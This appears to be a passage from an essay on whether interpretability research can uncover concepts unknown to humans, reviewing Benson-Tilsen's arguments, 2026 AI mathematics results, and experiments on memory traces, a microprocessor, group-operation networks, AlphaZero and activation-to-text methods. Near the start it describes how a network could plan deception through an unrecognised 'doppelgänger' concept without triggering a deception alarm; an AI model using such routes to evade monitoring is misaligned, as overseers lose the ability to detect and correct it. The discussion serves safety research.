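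Benson-Tilsen thought that empirical work on finding an AI's concepts was pretty useless, because researchers look for concepts they already recognise. This worries him because of two problems he described in earlier posts. The first is the conceptual Doppelgänger, a second concept that serves the same purpose as the one researchers have found, but in a form they don't recognise. If researchers located a network's concept of deception and set an alarm to go off when the network used it, the network might still plan a deception without triggering the alarm, using some other combination of ideas about what people will believe.

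The second problem is what he calls diasystemic novelty, a change that reorganises a whole system of ideas instead of adding an idea to it. An example from programming is rewriting a whole program in a different style that reveals its underlying structure, rather than adding a function. A researcher with a list of the network's old concepts might not notice such a change, or might find that the list no longer applies.

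One commenter replied that interpretability researchers were moving towards these problems. The commenter said that doppelgängers were already a standard criticism of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into a larger number of simpler features, and that researchers who study how networks change during training, sometimes abruptly, would probably run into diasystemic novelty. Benson-Tilsen asked whether there were any results yet, and the commenter didn't know of any clear progress. Benson-Tilsen replied that researchers seemed to want to think about these problems later, "which is understandable", but that this is what streetlighting looks like. He thought it could make sense to start with simple things, because that builds skills and tools, but said people should not confuse work that addresses the hard part with work that might do so one day.

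Benson-Tilsen then said that interpretability rests on a "deeply flawed" intuition that everything is there inside the network and people just have to learn to read it, and he linked to the koan. When the commenter remained unsure, Benson-Tilsen predicted that researchers who applied interpretability to real minds would get some easy results and then get stuck. The new methods that got them further would look more and more like reflecting on one's own thinking and then searching the other mind for something similar. Even this would "completely grind to a halt" once the other mind had concepts new to humanity.

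Events since then have partly fitted the prediction. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was turning from fully reverse-engineering networks to more pragmatic work. This could be a sign of a wall, although teams change priorities for many reasons. But the 2026 method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which translates activations into readable text, came from training networks and doesn't look much like introspection. Neither development confirms or refutes the prediction by Benson-Tilsen's own standards, because he made it about minds and denies that language models are minds, which he called another "dealbreaker" for current interpretability.

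Another commenter, who had argued that people could study Doppelgängers empirically, thought that useful research usually starts when somebody tries something simple and gets an odd result. The commenter added that it is hard to predict which part of a problem will be hardest before working on it, and that no topic is easy to study until someone develops a way to study it. Only a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, were working on interpretability full time, so the commenter considered the lack of research on a question poor evidence that nobody could study it.

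Benson-Tilsen agreed that odd results are valuable when you are looking at the right object. He also sketched an experiment of the kind the commenter wanted, in which a mind plays gambling games but has no explicit idea of probability. The researcher would have to notice, from a limited view of the mind's internals, that reasoning about probability was increasing in many places before the mind stated it openly. Benson-Tilsen didn't particularly recommend the study, since he prefers theory.

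The commenter asked how Benson-Tilsen would check such a theory against reality. He answered that humans are the only minds that exist at present, and that introspection gives the best access to them. The commenter replied that "my brain is a dirty lying liar". Benson-Tilsen answered that this makes introspection hard, but that it is still feedback. The same is true of any noisy instrument, but people who use one can usually estimate the noise, and he didn't offer a way to do so. He did say that he was using "introspection" to mean something close to rigorous philosophical argument, which other people can at least check for mistakes.

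### Language models and the mathematics of 2026

Benson-Tilsen gave a fuller account of what he thinks language models lack in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski. He distinguishes ideas that someone copies from ideas that someone has "originarily", meaning that the person is the idea's source, even if other people already have the same idea. For example, a child mostly works out what a chair is independently and then attaches the word "chair" to the result. He thinks that language models don't do this, and his evidence was that they did badly on truly novel tasks and needed far more data than people do.

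Demski had noticed the same weaknesses. A model could discuss an advanced branch of mathematics like a good textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked it to use the ideas in a slightly new way. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model tended to assume what it was supposed to prove. But Demski doubted that these limits were fundamental. Researchers in a competition called the BabyLM Challenge had trained models on about as much text as a person encounters and reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Developers were also training models on problems with checkable answers, which might take them beyond anything in human writing. Demski's optimism about proofs of new theorems turned out to be right within about a year.

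After language models had begun to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a commenter asked Benson-Tilsen whether this had changed his mind. He said "very little", and added that he had not evaluated the results. He thought proving something new was a much broader category than coming up with a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians started to take lots of concepts directly from the models' reasoning and use them in further theory, although even that might not be much of a step towards general intelligence. In an earlier exchange, he had said he would be impressed if, for example, a model were the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature.

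One result from 2026 comes close to this test. Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as 4, 6 and 9, in which no number divides another. Nature reported that the strategy used in the solution surprised specialists. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that everyone who had worked on the problem began with much the same moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas.

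The formula gives each number q a weight of log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. The weights of the divisors of n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors with nonzero weight are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12. Dividing the weights by log n turns them into probabilities, which mathematicians can use to define a random walk along numbers that divide one another. Such a walk can meet a primitive set at most once, because no member of the set divides another. This limits how large the set can be in the sense Erdős cared about.

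Tao and several colleagues, including Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, then developed the method in their own paper and used it to prove other conjectures. Mathematicians had apparently overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. So people did build further theory on an idea from a model's output, although this was one idea and Benson-Tilsen had asked for lots. In the koan, a hash table counts as a novel concept even though it combines remainders with numbered slots, both of which were familiar before 1953. The model's idea could therefore count as novel too, even if Benson-Tilsen objected that it only combined known ingredients. The combination also can't have been very easy to find if nobody made it for ninety years.

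In the summer of 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* still described conceptually new theories as largely beyond AI's reach, but guessed that this would change sooner rather than later. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is, in general, extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. This is much stronger evidence against Benson-Tilsen's view of language models than anything available in 2025. It doesn't quite meet his standard, since a construction can complete one proof without becoming a concept that mathematicians use elsewhere, and after two months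 it is too soon to tell whether this one will.

If language models do have new ideas of their own, Benson-Tilsen would have less reason to dismiss research on them, since he said it would be much more relevant if they were minds. But the models would also be closer to the point where he expects interpretability to stop, because they would have concepts that no human has.

In both cases mathematicians learned the new idea by reading a proof, and they didn't need to look at activations. That isn't possible in the koan, because nobody can ask the alien computer to write down how J-trees work. People may be able to learn new concepts from an AI by reading its explanations, if those are clear and honest. If it can't or won't explain its ideas that way, they have to work from its internals, as researchers have tried to do with the chess concepts of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

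## What experiments on memory traces, chips and neural networks show

The researchers whose experiments come closest to the koan were trying to speed up software, improve the methods of neuroscience, or find out what a neural network had learned, not to test the koan. Their results still bear on Red's argument, but how much depends on whether the researchers already had the concept they were looking for.

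### Naming a data structure from a memory trace

Itai and Slavkin (2007), in *Detecting Data Structures from Traces*, studied a problem very like Red's puzzle. They ran programs that searched a data structure, recorded the order in which each program visited memory addresses, and used classifiers to identify the structure from this record. The eight possible structures included lists, trees, arrays and a hash table that chains colliding items together. They trained the classifiers on 300 examples of each structure and tested them on 300 new ones.

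The main clue was which records came directly after which others. In a singly linked list, where each item points to the next, a search always goes from a given item to the same next item. In a binary tree, it can go to either of two. These patterns don't depend on where the records are stored, and Itai and Slavkin scattered the records at random so that the layout wouldn't reveal the answer. Red is right that the observation about slots 4, 5 and 6 becomes useless after a restart, but an observer can look for patterns that survive one.

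One classifier recognised 293 of the 300 hash tables. It mistook the other seven for singly linked lists, probably because the chains in a hash table are singly linked lists. Across all eight data structures, it was right 2,307 times out of 2,400, or 96 per cent. However, the traces already identified which record each address belonged to. The programs only searched, so no table grew, and each program used a single data structure. Accuracy was very sensitive to noise, which any real program with several data structures would produce.

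Most importantly, Itai and Slavkin supplied the list of candidate structures. A classifier trained this way has to pick one of eight names, so it would have called the aliens' J-trees a list or an array. Jung and Clark's tool, described in *DDT* (2009), also matches what it observes against a library of known structures. They point out that Cozzie and colleagues' system, which has no such library, might report two structures of type A and one of type B. From that report, Green would learn that two structures were alike but not what either was for.

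### Neuroscience methods on a chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the methods of neuroscience to study the MOS 6502, a chip that ran several early home computers and that engineers understand completely. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). They had the complete data that Red offers Blue, and they could also intervene in the chip.

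They first disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. Disabling any of the other 385 affected some games but not all. These transistors aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each does a small part of a simple job, such as adding, that some games use and others don't.

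Neuroscientists often plot how strongly a neuron responds to some feature of the world. When Jonas and Kording did the same for the chip's transistors, a few seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they have no direct part in setting it. Jonas and Kording also mapped cause and effect between regions of the chip by testing whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. The maps correctly showed the registers, small internal stores, affecting the accumulator, where results of arithmetic go. For Pitfall, though, the map did not show the accumulator's effect on the registers.

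Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components. Some rose and fell with the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both findings are true, but the researchers could recognize these patterns only because they compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

Jonas and Kording warn that a brain isn't a processor. The games were also poor probes because each uses many functions at once. Disabling transistors would have been more informative with a program that repeated a single calculation. Jonas and Kording were testing what they call the naive use of standard methods, whereas a working scientist would use one odd result to plan the next experiment. The study therefore shows that these methods were not enough by themselves, but it doesn't show what a persistent investigator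 could do with them.

Jonas and Kording also remark that if somebody could guess the right structure, it would be "reasonably easy to test". Someone who understood binary numbers, for instance, might look for an adder and find it. This is Red's distinction between checking an idea and coming up with it, and they reached it without any interest in defending introspection. Because they already knew how a processor works, they could tell that the methods had fallen short, but not how long someone who had never heard of a processor would have needed to understand one, by this route or by Red's.

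### Rival readings of one small network

Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways. Several teams have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and output the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. The rearrangements form a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Although the researchers could see the whole network, try every possible input, and draw on more than a century of mathematics about groups, they disagreed about what the network was doing.

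Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. The hours on a clock are a simpler group that illustrates this. Each hour counts as a rotation of 30 degrees, so adding 8 and 7 means rotating by 240 degrees and then by 210. The total, 450 degrees, is equivalent to 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The answer can be read off by scoring every hour by twice the cosine of its angle from the result. 3 o'clock gets the highest score, 2, while 2 o'clock and 4 o'clock each get about 1.73. These rotations are small matrices, and rearrangements of cards need larger ones.

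Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in one network's outputs. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the parts that were important according to their account, the network stopped working. They knew of no earlier description of this algorithm, but they built it from a well-established branch of mathematics.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrix is a single number. They thought that the network tracks individual cards. Suppose it has to work out whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first rearrangement moves that card to one of places 1 to 5, which a neuron codes as −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The second brings a card to place 1 from one of places 1 to 5, which the neuron codes as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two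 codes add up to zero only when the two places match, which means that the card from place 5 ends up in place 1. If both are place 2, for example, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. Twenty-five such checks, one for every pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify the whole rearrangement. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements that pass one of these checks a coset.

Stander and colleagues say the first step in this kind of work is "staring at the weights and activations", which Red thinks won't get Blue very far. They noticed that one neuron took only a few distinct values. Then they compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups, the smaller groups inside the 120-element group, and found that over 99 per cent fitted one to at least some degree. Green might also have noticed the distinct values, but would have had no list of subgroups to compare them with.

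According to Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, both readings were partly right. Suppose four cards sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Rotating or reflecting the tetrahedron so that it fits its old outline makes the corners change places, so the matrix that moves the solid also rearranges the cards. Wu and colleagues found sets of points like these corners in the networks' weights, and both earlier teams had missed them.

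They also set a demanding test of understanding, which was to prove how accurate a network is faster than by trying every input. For 100 networks trained on five cards, their proofs took about a third of the time and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from either earlier reading. They then repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the card-tracking account could not fit, and the results were in the same direction as before. Interventions can show that an explanation is wrong, but passing them is weaker evidence that it is right.

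The dispute is only partly resolved, because Wu and colleagues claim to understand about half of the networks they examined. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea of cosets, in an approximate form, to networks that do clock arithmetic. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, reports the empirical finding that trained networks use some of a group's basic sets of matrices. Nobody can yet predict which ones a network will use after training.

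All three teams began with the concepts they needed, and it still took about twenty months to get from the first reading to one that covers half the networks. That is more difficulty than Red's argument requires, since Red blames the difficulty on missing concepts. However, Wu and colleagues examined the networks' weights and found a structure that nobody had been looking for, and they had to make up a name for it. So they did get a new concept from the inside of a network, though it was a small one and close to many they already had.

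In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) hope that small networks could sometimes reveal the structure of new mathematical objects. So far they have tested for concepts mathematicians already know, such as subgroups and the operation that changes nothing.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best apparent counterexample to the koan comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people lack and teach them to grandmasters. Unlike the researchers who studied hash tables or groups, they did not know in advance what they would find.

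They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to be difficult. For each position they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and some weaker lines that it had rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, for which the weighted sum of the activations was higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones at every step. (For plans that avoid something, the sum had to be lower.) Each set of weights was a candidate concept.

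The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activations for AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every thousand of the original candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter measures what happens in human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so an idea that strong players know but seldom get to use could pass it.

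Four of the world's best grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which fit the following counts if each player had the same number of puzzles in each phase.

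| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but that would happen one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to get better or worse. Nearly half of the gain came from the first player, who started at zero, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before.

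The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions. The players may have improved because they had warmed up, or because the later puzzles were easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may have varied. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as its tendency to give up material for active pieces. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with the student network, which learned much more from positions that showed a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they note that a concept that can be taught to a network may not be teachable to a person.

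The players can't have succeeded by memorising moves, because the final puzzles were new. It is harder to say whether they had learned a concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated to the same square. That weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four after it, which is very little evidence. With another concept, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards.

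Schut and colleagues say that provoking a pawn with a bishop is familiar, but that sacrificing a queen for long-term advantage may be new. They count new ways of using existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and many of their examples look like known ideas with different priorities. So the grandmasters already knew many related concepts, whereas Green knows none. The study also didn't use Red's tests of understanding, such as whether a player could explain the idea well enough for someone else to use it.

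Activations helped to choose the puzzles, but the players learned from moves and calculations, which they could read like any other chess analysis, so nobody had to work out what the activations meant. Even so, researchers used a network's internals to find concepts they couldn't have named beforehand, and the lessons seem to have helped some of the best players in the world. Red gives us no reason to expect that. A better experiment would teach some grandmasters with random positions from AlphaZero's games, swap the early and late puzzles for half of them, and ask everyone to explain what they had learned.

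### New words and translated activations

The chess study used examples to convey AlphaZero's concepts because there were no words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people will need new words for such concepts. They say the grandmasters successfully learned alien concepts, but 24 correct answers out of 52 are not enough to show this.

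Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the numbers that represent that word. To get a word for the model's own idea of a good answer, they trained it on answers that the model had scored high or low. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, the model gave them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were extremely "not good". One "good" answer was effusive, and a "not good" one was a refusal. This difference is informative, but it can be described without a new concept. They accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

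In follow-up experiments, reported in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or one-sentence answers. They then asked the model to explain each word and put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word. On average, the words moved the model 92 per cent of the way from its usual behaviour to the intended one, and the explanations 83 per cent.

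The model offered "lack" as a synonym for one-sentence answers, which looked like a mistake. But when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different model also became much briefer. So an English explanation can affect models in ways that people wouldn't guess from reading it. After testing "lack", the researchers could say that it meant something like "short". They had chosen most of the concepts themselves. One exception was the concept of answers to which a stronger model assigns a higher probability. People could use the word for it to ask for such answers without knowing what the answers have in common.

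The method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doesn't need anyone to choose a concept first. It uses two copies of a language model. One receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes this as turning Claude's thoughts into text, though the descriptions capture only about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. They also contain false details, so a description of a passage about a royal dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions.

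Despite these errors, the descriptions can lead to discoveries. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In another case, the descriptions showed the model planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned the description back into an activation and inserted it into the model, which then changed its rhyme about half the time. Both discoveries were about a particular model and involved concepts that people already had, such as a first language or a planned rhyme.

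Ordinary words could convey a new concept, just as a few paragraphs can explain a hash table to someone new to it. But the training doesn't reward explaining concepts to people. The model that writes the descriptions first learns from summaries by another Claude model, and a penalty during later training helps to keep its language readable. The reward depends on whether a copy of the same model can rebuild the activation from the description. If both copies have a concept that people lack, a brief allusion may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation but mean nothing to a human reader. The concept could also be in the 20 to 40 per cent that the descriptions miss. To find out whether the descriptions can teach people a new concept, researchers would have to give them to people who don't yet understand it and test what those people can newly do.
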